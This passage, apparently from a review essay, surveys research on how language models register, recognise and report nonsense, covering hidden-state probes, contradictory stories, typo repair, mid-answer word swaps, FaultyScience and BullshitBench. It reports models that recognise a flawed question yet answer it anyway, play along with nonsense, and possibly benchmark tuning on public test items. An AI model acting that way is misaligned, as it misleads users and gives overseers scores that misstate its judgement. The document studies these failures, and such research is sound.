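In an early study, *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran 1,000 ordinary sentences through three older models and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the hidden states at each layer, without using any labelled nonsense. They then measured how far a new sentence's states lay from the centre of the curve.

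In the lower layers, distance mostly reflected how rare the words were. In RoBERTa, the best of the three models, grammatical errors such as "The cats won't eating the food" began to stand out at layers 3 and 4 of 12. Errors of meaning such as "The cats won't bake the food" generally stood out only from layer 9, although one set, which included a pilot who "amazed the airplane", stood out early. In the other two models, BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical errors stood out.

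Sentences that merely clashed with common sense, such as one in which prosecutors accuse sheriffs rather than defendants of a crime, did not stand out at any layer. Yet RoBERTa's output probabilities favoured the ordinary word in 94% of the pairs in that set. So the model had the relevant information, but the method did not detect it because the hidden states as a whole were not unusual. A detector that flags only unusual states would probably miss plausible-looking nonsense for the same reason.

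### Stories that contradict themselves

Psychologists study how people notice contradictions by giving them short stories in which a late sentence clashes with something stated earlier. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave such stories to language models. They took 18 pairs of stories from a reading study by Rizzella and O'Brien and wrote seven more pairs with help from the AI model Claude and feedback from psychologists. The two versions of each story differ only in a passage near the middle. In one story, the incoherent version establishes in that passage that Mary is a vegetarian, and she later orders a cheeseburger. She orders it in the coherent version too, but nothing in the middle passage conflicts with her order.

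The team tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of which reason in writing before they answer. In all six, the critical sentence had a higher perplexity on average when it contradicted the story. The team then trained linear probes on the last token of the critical sentence and the last token of the story, keeping both versions of each story on the same side of the train-test split. Chance accuracy for the probes was 50%. The team also asked each model to rate every story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt.

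| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the story's end | Mean rating, coherent version | Mean rating, contradictory version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

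The probes at the critical sentence were right at least 80% of the time, but in four of the six models the average ratings of the two versions differed by less than one point. Qwen2.5 7B rated them almost identically. Asking a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not give better results, and written reasoning did not reliably help either. In one case, Qwen3-8B described a character's extra workouts before and after walks as odd, although they contradicted nothing in the story.

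The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples and the researchers placed them at the one sentence that mattered, whereas a model rating a story has to find the contradiction itself. Probes at the end of the story are closer to the situation of a model that has just finished reading, and in the smaller models these probes were right only 60% to 68% of the time.

De Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. The information may fade as the model processes the rest of the story. Or it may stay at the critical sentence, where a probe on the last token would miss it but later tokens can still retrieve it through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions. They support fading by pointing out that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best probe at the end and the best ratings. But Qwen2.5 72B had an equally good probe at the end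 and a much smaller gap between its ratings, so fading can't be the whole explanation. With only 50 stories, each story accounts for two percentage points, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

### Settings and characters

Ten of the 25 contradictions were between an event and its setting, such as Tim putting on old faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant. The other 15 were between a character's behaviour and an established trait, as with Mary. The probes did better on the setting conflicts. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models can detect these from general knowledge, since jeans and formal restaurants rarely appear together in text. Ordering a cheeseburger is ordinary, so detecting Mary's contradiction requires keeping track of what the story said about her.

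People took about the same time to read the critical sentence in both kinds of story, 1,968 milliseconds for setting conflicts and 1,914 for character conflicts. The difference was not statistically significant, although the reading study was not designed to make this comparison.

The team also cites perplexity, which rose more for setting conflicts, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In Llama 3.1 70B, with the 18 original pairs, average perplexity nearly doubled in both cases, from 6.3 to 11.7 for character conflicts and from 16.0 to 31.3 for setting conflicts. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal per token, so equal ratios correspond to equal increases in surprisal. In two of the six models, surprisal rose more for character conflicts. The evidence for a difference therefore comes mainly from the probes, with 10 stories of one kind and 15 of the other.

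De Langis and colleagues warn that the probes may have detected unexpectedness, which often accompanies incoherence but also makes many good stories good. The stories they used can't separate the two, because none contains an event that is surprising but consistent. A partial check would be to train a second probe to predict the model's own probabilities from the same hidden states, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) did in its work on grammar. If the coherence probe only duplicated the second probe, it would provide no information beyond surprisal.

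*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Dutch experiments with incoherent stories. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning "again" eats an apple. This makes no sense, since she had not eaten an apple before. In another version, the earlier sentence mentions only pears. Both versions are equally incoherent, but all the models tested gave "apple" a higher probability when the word had already appeared. People also read the sentence faster in that case. The paper reports that linear probes nevertheless found information about coherence in the models' hidden states.

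### Directions for the impossible and the inconceivable

Lepori and colleagues looked for directions that separate the four categories of *Shades of Zero*: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. They started from pairs of sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable), and took the hidden state at the final full stop of each. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives what they call a modal difference vector:

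$$\bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^{+})-h(x_i^{-})\big)$$

To classify a new pair, they projected both hidden states onto this vector and compared the results.

The vectors came from sentences that were inconceivable because an abstract noun, such as "sigh", replaced a concrete one. The most informative tests used sentences that were inconceivable because a lifeless thing had a role that needs a living one, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". Counting words can't distinguish this sentence from "The teacher bought the laptop", because both contain the same words. In other pairs, either a microscope or a traveller funds some scientific research. The microscope is more closely related to research but can't fund it, and sentence probabilities gave systematically wrong answers on these pairs. The vectors were reliable on both kinds of pair in models with at least two billion parameters,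 but results were mixed in smaller models.

A detector that receives one sentence has no pair to compare, but Lepori and colleagues also studied single sentences. They used each sentence's position along three of their vectors to predict how people would classify it. Only 5% of people thought it possible to clean a cloud. The prediction from the vectors in Gemma 2 9B was 9%, while the prediction from the sentence's probability was 57%. The vectors also captured some human uncertainty. For staying awake for five days, the prediction was that 67% of people would call it possible, and 53% did. These predictions required data on how people had classified other sentences, so a detector built this way would need similar examples.

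The vectors that separate inconceivable sentences from the rest appeared in smaller models, at earlier layers and earlier in training than the others. The vector that separates improbable from impossible sentences appeared last. This is encouraging for nonsense detection, but inconceivable sentences, such as one about a cake inside a sigh, are blatant nonsense, and subtler kinds might not show up as early.

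Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions. They multiplied a vector by five and added it to the hidden states while a model was writing. Gemma 2 2B normally continues "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" or "ruler". It produced "telescope" with the vector for impossible events and "word" with the one for inconceivable events. The continuations became more surprising in the expected order. They call this evidence preliminary. They compared the altered models only with unaltered ones, and adding an arbitrary vector of the same size might also have produced stranger text.

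### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tests whether a linear probe can also recognise sentences that are nonsensical for logical reasons. Lee wrote 17 families of sentences, each with an original, three rewordings and a coherent sentence on the same subject. In one family, the original describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the coherent sentence describes a square drawn inside a circle. Another family contrasts "This sentence is false" with "The previous sentence is false". Gemma 3 4B had to classify each of the 85 sentences as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, with the last label reserved for open puzzles such as whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

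Gemma chose the expected label 55.3% of the time. It called 58 of the 85 sentences paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. If the three labels other than "coherent" are merged, Gemma was right about 92.6% of the problematic sentences but only 41.2% of the coherent ones. With the stories, models made the opposite error and accepted too much. The prompt may have contributed, because only one of the four labels meant that nothing was wrong.

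Lee trained a probe at every layer on the hidden state just before Gemma began its answer, keeping each family together. Because 68 of the 85 sentences were problematic, Lee scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on problematic sentences and the accuracy on the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.50 at the input to the first layer, rose to 0.69 at layer 12, peaked at 0.79 at layer 18 and was 0.76 at the end. Gemma's own answers scored 0.67 on the same measure.

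Control classifiers that used only surface features of the sentences scored close to chance. One that used the number of tokens scored 0.54, and those that used word or letter sequences scored at most 0.52. Lee also shuffled the labels within each family 1,999 times to see how often chance would produce a peak as high as 0.79. The result remained significant after correction for the number of layers tested (p = 0.018).

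Despite these controls, Lee does not claim that the probe found a concept of impossibility. A self-contradictory sentence, a square circle and a rebuilt ship fail in different ways, and the researcher chose the label that groups them. Every coherent sentence in the study was also a control sentence, so the probe might have learned some difference in how Lee wrote the two groups. Lee also did not alter the hidden states to see whether Gemma's answers would change. The probe may have found a general sign that a sentence is hard to interpret in an ordinary way. Such a sign would be useful for detecting nonsense, as long as coherent but unusual sentences don't trigger it too. Lee proposes tests set in artificial worlds whose rules the prompt spells out, and experiments that change the hidden states directly.

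### How corrupted text is recoverable

The words in all these experiments were intact. When words are garbled, a model may recover the intended text partway through its layers and continue as if the input had been intact.

Shuffling the inner letters of English words destroys little of the information needed to identify them. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words that become indistinguishable from another word when the order of their inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. They found only 1,372 among nearly 1.1 million distinct words in a large collection of British texts. Context usually resolves these cases. BERT picked the right word in 96.6% of about 2.5 million sentences, though the rest of each sentence was intact, which makes the task easier than reading a fully scrambled page.

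Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that repair typing errors. They gave models definitions with typos, such as "a youneg s5wan" for a cygnet, and looked for neurons (individual units inside a layer) that were more active than with the correct spelling. Because a misspelling also breaks a word into more tokens, they included a control in which correctly spelled words were split into the same number of tokens. They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to errors.

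Switching off these neurons in Gemma 2 2B reduced accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. But accuracy on correctly spelled definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%. The neurons therefore affect the output, which a probe alone could not have shown. They also contribute to general language processing, so a developer could not simply treat their activity as a sign of misspelling.

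### Two phases of repair

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced how models repair corrupted input from layer to layer. They first trained small models only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When zeros replaced a tenth of the numbers, the larger model still predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% when 30% of the numbers were replaced and to 23% when half were.

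Garg and Beck used activation patching to find out where the repair takes place. They ran the model on a corrupted sequence, replaced the hidden states at certain positions with those from the intact sequence, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. A large change means that the model's computation at those positions affects the answer.

In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching a corrupted position had almost no effect, less than patching an uncorrupted one. In the last layers, the effects were concentrated at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Garg and Beck describe this as two phases, in which early layers handle the corruption where it occurs and later layers gather the result where the model uses it. They found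 the same shift in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though its depth varied by task.

Garg and Beck gave language models questions in which they had deleted or replaced words, shuffled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences. One question with shuffled letters read "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly by rubbing tehm", and asked which skin surface would produce the most heat. The answer choices, including "dry palms", were intact. Garg and Beck counted an input as repaired if the model answered correctly, which is a generous criterion for multiple-choice questions. With half its words replaced, the same question began "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them", but a model might still correctly pick "dry palms" from the choices alone.

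A linear probe on the hidden state after the first layer could predict, before the model had produced any output, which inputs would lead to a wrong answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.749 to 0.797 across models. When Garg and Beck flagged the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk, 58% to 77% of them led to failure, but the flagged inputs accounted for only 16% to 33% of all failures. A system could use such a probe to ask for a cleaner copy of the input, and a similar probe might work inside a speech recogniser or page reader.

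This AUROC comes from a mixture of lightly and heavily corrupted inputs. Heavy corruption causes more failures, so the probe could do fairly well just by estimating how damaged the text is. That would still be useful in practice, but it would be weaker evidence about whether the model can repair a particular text.

### Whether repair leaves anything to report

These results suggest that models better at understanding damaged text may be worse at reporting the damage, though none of the studies tested this. If a model's layers turn "wnats" into nearly the same hidden state as "wants", the more completely they repair the word, the less information remains to distinguish the garbled sentence from a clean one.

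Results from Garg and Beck's number models give some support to this idea. When the larger model repaired a sequence, its hidden states at the final position stayed close to those for the intact sequence, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means two states point in the same direction. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. This difference was less consistent in the language models.

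Another of their results is evidence against it. They trained a separate probe to tell corrupted inputs from clean ones. On the science questions, its AUROC in the five language models was between 0.95 and 0.97 in the first layer, then rose to about 0.99 and stayed there almost to the end. In the ten-layer number model, where plausible wrong numbers replaced the correct ones, the AUROC rose from 0.60 in the first layer to 0.80 in the last. So evidence of corruption persisted through the layers, and in this case it became easier to detect.

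But these figures average over repaired and unrepaired inputs and over mild and severe damage. A probe can easily recognise a question that has lost most of its words, but might do much worse on a question with one misspelled word that the model has repaired perfectly. The internal states may also keep evidence of an error that has little influence on the output. In that case, the model would fail to mention the error because of what it learned to say, and training could change this more easily than if the evidence were lost.

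The most direct test would be to keep the kind and amount of corruption fixed and measure, at each layer, how well a probe detects corruption in repaired inputs and in unrepaired ones. If repair removes the evidence, detection should get worse with depth, and more so for the repaired inputs. Researchers could also ask the model whether the text contained errors and see whether it misses more of them when it has answered the question correctly. Finally, they could add the direction for "corrupted" to the hidden states of a clean text. If the model uses that information, it should report errors that aren't there.

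Retraining offers another way to test whether getting better at repairing corrupted text makes a model worse at reporting it. Garg and Beck trained the ten-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers replaced by zeros, which raised the level of corruption at which it was still right half the time from 40% to 90%. They also trained Llama 3 8B on corrupted questions, which generally made it more robust. If there is a trade-off, the retrained Llama should answer more garbled questions correctly than the original but report fewer of the errors in them.

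## The gap between registering nonsense and saying so

When a model answers a senseless question as if it were ordinary, it may have missed the problem or detected it and answered anyway. Telling these cases apart requires separating three abilities. A model registers an anomaly if the anomaly changes its next-token probabilities. It recognises the anomaly if it answers correctly when asked whether anything is wrong. It reports the anomaly if it points out the problem unprompted.

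Registering nonsense is the least demanding, because an unusual but sensible word also changes the probabilities. A model can register nonsense without recognizing it. The contradictory stories used by de Langis and colleagues raised perplexity in every model, but some models rated them about as coherent as the consistent versions. Reporting matters most in everyday use, because people who don't suspect a fault won't ask about one.

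### Swapping a word in mid-answer

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, compared registering nonsense with reporting it by altering models' answers while the models were writing them. A model gets a simple question, such as what the capital of Australia is. Each time it writes "the", a program replaces the word with an unrelated one, such as "canoe", and the model continues from the altered text, so the position of the nonsense is known. Cetoli combined 100 questions with 101 replacements (100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for a false memory that many people share), giving 10,100 trials for each of 19 openly available models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters.

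Cetoli measured how strongly each model registered a swap by taking the average surprisal of the next eight tokens and subtracting the average for the model's untampered answer to the same question. The measure excluded the replacement word because the model had not chosen it. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats per token, which means that the typical token was between 6% and 42% less probable than in the model's normal answer.

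To measure reporting, a jury of three language models read each reply and voted on whether it remarked on an odd word, whether it still gave the right answer, whether it became repetitive or incoherent, and whether it said outright that something had replaced a word. A single reply could do all four.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Flagged an odd word | Derailed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
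| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 82% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 79% | 36% |

The models flagged the nonsense in 1% to 46% of their replies, and how often a model did so had little to do with how much its surprisal rose. The correlation across the 19 models is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

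Most replies derailed. In one answer about Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" before correcting itself to Canberra. Other replies mentioned the out-of-place word but explained it wrongly. After "Rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B wrote an apology saying it had meant to write "That's all!". When "doormat" appeared in its answer about the English alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that the word was probably a typo in the question. Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that something had replaced a word, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies. The phrase "Mandela effect", which could have served as a hint, increased derailment from 78% to 89% and flagging from 16% to 22%.

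Almost no replies named the substitution, which is understandable because nothing in the text shows that a program changed the word, and "typo" is a sensible guess for a stray "doormat". The flagging rate is a fairer measure of whether a model noticed, though it may be too low for some models because the program kept replacing "the" while they tried to explain themselves. Models that reason at length before answering also had only 256 tokens for both the reasoning and the answer, which may partly explain gpt-oss-20B's poor result.

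The surprisal figures have a weakness too. The answer diverges after the first swap, so Cetoli is comparing two different texts, and an answer that has derailed may be surprising for that reason alone. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough test would continue both the altered and the unaltered text for eight tokens at every swap. The result shows that the swaps disturbed every model's predictions, but not that every model identified the word as wrong.

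### Asking whether a question is faulty

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) compares whether language models recognise faulty questions with whether they report the faults. About 100 students supplied science questions containing natural mistakes. The researchers removed questions with obvious faults, such as strings of gibberish, and two annotators judged the rest. The resulting dataset, FaultyScience, has more than 15,000 questions. The researchers classed 28% as nonsensical, while the others contradict themselves, leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise.

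One question gives a classifier's accuracy (95%), precision (90%) and recall (85%) on balanced data and asks for its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 put the two numbers into the formula and answered 0.874. But the three figures can't all be true. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative cases. A recall of 85% means 85 hits and 15 misses, and a precision of 90% then means about 9 false alarms. That makes about 24 errors in 200 cases, or an accuracy of about 88%. When asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 replied that the figures were incompatible.

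The main test used 1,000 questions that both annotators considered faulty, 125 from each of eight disciplines. The team gave them to four models with three different prompts. The first prompt asked only for an answer. The second also told the model to state any issue that prevented an answer. The third asked whether the question had such an issue, yes or no, and why.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether there is an issue |
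|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

Qwen2.5-72B recognised almost every fault when asked and reported about one in nine unprompted. Ahn and colleagues call this the know-act gap.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every question in the test was faulty, so a program that always said yes would score 100% in the last column. Cetoli avoided asking models whether they had noticed anything, citing research that found a bias towards yes. Gemma 3 4B also found fault with many coherent sentences in the experiment on contradictions and paradoxes. Some of the recognition is real, since GPT-4 explained the F1 question correctly, but measuring how much would require mixing sound questions in with the faulty ones.

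*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) describes a test in which models received both ordinary math problems and altered versions that no longer made sense. To score the replies, the researchers first searched them for expressions like "unreasonable". Models solved the original problems more often than they objected to the altered ones, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain all the failures. They were also very good at accepting the originals as reasonable, so their mistakes in this test were mostly failures to object.

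Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) report results for 19 models in a later version of *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*. GPT-4o often went ahead as if the problem were well posed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, was more sensitive to the faults, but it often gave long, meaningless replies that never reached a conclusion. Such replies are hardly better for the user than a wrong answer. Different prompts and further training both improved detection, with trade-offs that Ma and colleagues describe as minor.

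Asking a model about a text doesn't always get it to flag nonsense, and much depends on the question. Malay Mail's *‘Ripe for exploitation’* (2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, who had OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rate the literary quality of short texts. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. Further versions added mythology, bodily references and technical jargon until almost no sense remained. The models consistently rated the near-nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on.

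A high mark for style doesn't prove that the models judged the text coherent, since people admire some poems they can't interpret. But Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's assessment of it. This is a concern for any system that uses one model to check another's output.

### Training a model to check first

Ahn and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training a model to choose between answering a question and diagnosing it. The retrained model begins every reply with a marker that shows which task it chose. A diagnosis states whether the question is valid and why.

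The training data came from a model's own behaviour. For each question in the training set, the team collected the reply to the plain prompt and the reply to the prompt that asked about issues, and put the matching marker in front of each. The training objective for a question is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{question}}=\mathcal{L}^{D}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{G}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{D}$ is the loss on the diagnosis and $\mathcal{L}^{G}$ the loss on the ordinary answer. Each of these adds the loss on the marker to the average loss on the remaining tokens, so that the single marker counts as much as all the text after it. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which gives diagnoses more weight.

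Training Qwen2.5-72B on its own outputs raised its FaultyScience score with the plain prompt from 10.8% to 67.8%. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, barely changed, from 34.2% to 33.9%. This is good evidence that much of the failure to report nonsense is a habit that training can change.

It is less clear whether the model learned to tell faulty questions from sound ones. All the training questions came from FaultyScience, so at least one annotator had judged each one faulty, and each appeared with both markers. If the model gives the diagnosis marker a probability of $p$, the marker's contribution to the objective is $-\log p-0.6\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=1/1.6$, or 0.625. The objective therefore pushes the model to diagnose about five in eight questions like those it trains on, but doesn't train it to treat sound questions differently.

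A version distilled from GPT began with the diagnosis marker on 54% of the FaultyScience test questions, but also on 32% of a set of causal judgement questions and 20% of GPQA, neither of which contains faulty questions. The text after the marker did not always match it. On the causal judgement questions, 13% of the replies were actually diagnoses, and on GPQA none were. The lower rates on sound questions are encouraging, but those two sets are multiple choice and nine tenths of FaultyScience is open-ended, so the model may have been responding partly to the format. A better test would pair each faulty question with a corrected version.

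Even after retraining, the model tended to correct small anomalies without mentioning them. One question described gears that weigh −2 kg and −5 kg, and a robot arm that can lift −40 kg. The model answered as if the minus signs were not there. Ahn and colleagues suggest that it treats such signs as typing errors, much as a transcriber silently turns "prbolem" into "problem".

### BullshitBench

The questions in FaultyScience look like flawed exercises. Those in Peter Gostev's BullshitBench have no sensible answer at all, but use real professional terms in a plausible way. Gostev used 13 techniques to write the 100 questions in the second version, which cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes a finance question that asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly EBITDA (a measure of earnings) is due to the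 font weight of its invoice templates and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. A company could look up all these things, but there is no reason to think that fonts and colours affect its earnings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every reply. A reply is green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it raises some problems but still goes along with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. Green is worth 2 points, amber 1 and red 0, and the final score is the average of the three judges' scores.

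In spring 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Green replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
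| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

These differences are recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's models then improved from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models improved from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. The leading developers have since replaced all these models, so the table shows how much models of one period differed rather than what the best models can do now.

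Larger models generally did better, but size doesn't explain the ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scored 78%.

More reasoning often didn't help either. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark's methods, compares the same model with more and less reasoning in 25 pairs of configurations. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Claude models gained an average of only 0.04 points out of 2, and the others lost an average of 0.04. Some models lost more, including those from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, which lost an average of 0.27.

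A model could score well on this benchmark without good judgement. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get full marks, and the score doesn't show how often a model rejects unusual but sensible questions. The questions are also public, so developers can train on them. Heilig suspects something like this happened with the literary texts. After the results of an earlier experiment came out, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment".

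### Whether the score measures detection

Arena describes its results as detection rates. Ashita Orbis objects that the judges score pushback, which a model can withhold even when it has detected the nonsense. The judges' instructions support this reading. A reply scores 0 if it reinterprets the nonsensical terms as a metaphor and then answers, or if it gives the user something to act on without challenging what is incoherent about the question.

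When asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave this reply 0, the same score as a reply that treated the term as established law.

To find out how common this is, the critique searches the 8,000 published replies for phrases such as "not a real concept". Of 3,242 red replies, 194 (6%) contained one. This is a count of phrase matches rather than of replies that a person has read and classified. It could well be too low, because the same search found a match in only a third of the green replies, all of which clearly rejected their questions. A looser search that included words like "metaphor" and "analogy" matched 25% of red replies, but those words are more common in red replies than in green ones. A model that is playing along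 is as likely to use them, so the larger figure is poor evidence of detection.

Scoring the 194 replies amber instead of red hardly changes the ranking. Anthropic's average rises from 1.35 to 1.36, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78 and DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.48. Favouritism among the judges doesn't explain Claude's lead either. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did, while the Claude judge scored Anthropic's slightly lower.

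The critique also argues that reasoning lowers scores by making replies longer. With more reasoning, Claude models' replies became 47 characters shorter on average, while other models' replies became 155 characters longer. Changes in length and score had a correlation of −0.38, so changes in length account for about 14% of the variation in score changes. Longer replies may also result from accepting the premise, which gives a model more to write about.

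One of the critique's examples is unconvincing on this point. When run without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question outright, but with reasoning it called the question magnificent and offered to answer it with ideas from psychology. The critique interprets this as deeper understanding, but the passage it quotes doesn't show that the model still considered the question senseless.

The obvious reply to the objection, defensible even according to the critique, is that only what reaches the user counts. If someone asks how to treat a medical condition that doesn't exist, and the model mentions that the term is unusual but then gives a treatment plan, that person may follow the plan despite the remark. Ahn and colleagues applied a similar rule, giving their retrained model credit only if it named the fault and did not go on to answer a corrected version of the question.

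Pushback is the right measure for users, but developers who want to improve a model also need to know whether it detected the nonsense. A model that detects nonsense and answers anyway may need only training to point it out, whereas one that doesn't detect it has to learn more about the subject. The text of a reply can't distinguish these cases, because a model may detect nonsense without mentioning it. Developers would have to ask the model directly whether a question makes sense, using sound questions as a control, or train a probe on its hidden states.

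### Why models answer anyway

The most common explanation is that training teaches models to answer whatever people ask. Developers train chat assistants on examples of helpful replies, and most of the questions in them presumably have answers. Arena proposes that reasoning models are similarly rewarded for solving the problem they receive, so they use extra reasoning to construct an answer rather than to examine the question. Scoring rules that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance also encourage models to answer.

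Ahn and colleagues looked for such tendencies in 646 cases in which GPT-4 recognised a fault when asked but otherwise answered as usual. In about 35% of the cases, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. One question described a collection of card decks that contained 543 club cards, of which Jake held 561 and returned 111. GPT-4 calculated that 93 were left. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense. One question wrongly equated quenching with tempering, two different treatments of metal, and then asked about enthalpy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy. In another 12%, it appeared to prefer giving any useful-sounding reply over objecting.

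These categories describe the replies but don't explain what causes them. Ahn and colleagues propose that the cause is that models generate text token by token, without a separate step for deciding whether to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude models also generate text token by token, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91% of Gostev's questions. The differences between developers and the effect of retraining Qwen point to training instead.

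It's less clear what kind of training works. Anthropic has said that the developers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek collected Claude's replies on a large scale, with more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax. Ashita Orbis found that these models averaged 0.65 points on BullshitBench, while models with no known connection to Claude averaged 0.66. Perhaps few of the exchanges contained nonsense, so there was little pushback to imitate.

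Another explanation is that models associate sentence patterns with topics and answer when the input fits a familiar pattern. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News article on this research, Zewe gives the example of a model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" Such a model may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

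The research behind it is *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, by Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025). They trained three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact always came with its own sentence pattern. Then they changed the wording in several ways and counted how often the models still produced the expected word, such as "France" for Paris.

| Wording | Example | Familiar pattern | Pattern from another topic |
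|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Opposite meaning | Where is Paris undefined? | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13–24% | 24–27% |

For well-formed sentences, accuracy roughly halved when a fact was put in a sentence pattern from another topic, even if the models had gotten the fact right before. When the wording had the opposite meaning, the models still gave the usual answer at least 90% of the time, so the meaning of those sentences had little effect on their answers.

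The example about sitting and clouds is much weaker evidence. With random words, the models gave the expected answer in at most 27% of cases, and a familiar pattern didn't make that answer more likely. When a model does answer "France", the association between Paris and France is a simpler explanation. Zewe's statement that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense fits the results for opposite meanings better than those for random words.

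The results with opposite meanings are also limited evidence, because Shaib and colleagues had just trained these models to complete pairs of names in fixed sentences, and they counted correct completions, not objections. They found similar drops in ready-made models such as GPT-4o, but call those results speculative because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on. Familiar patterns could plausibly explain why a model fails to recognise nonsense, but they explain less about why a model that recognises it when asked doesn't mention it otherwise.

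### The Moses illusion

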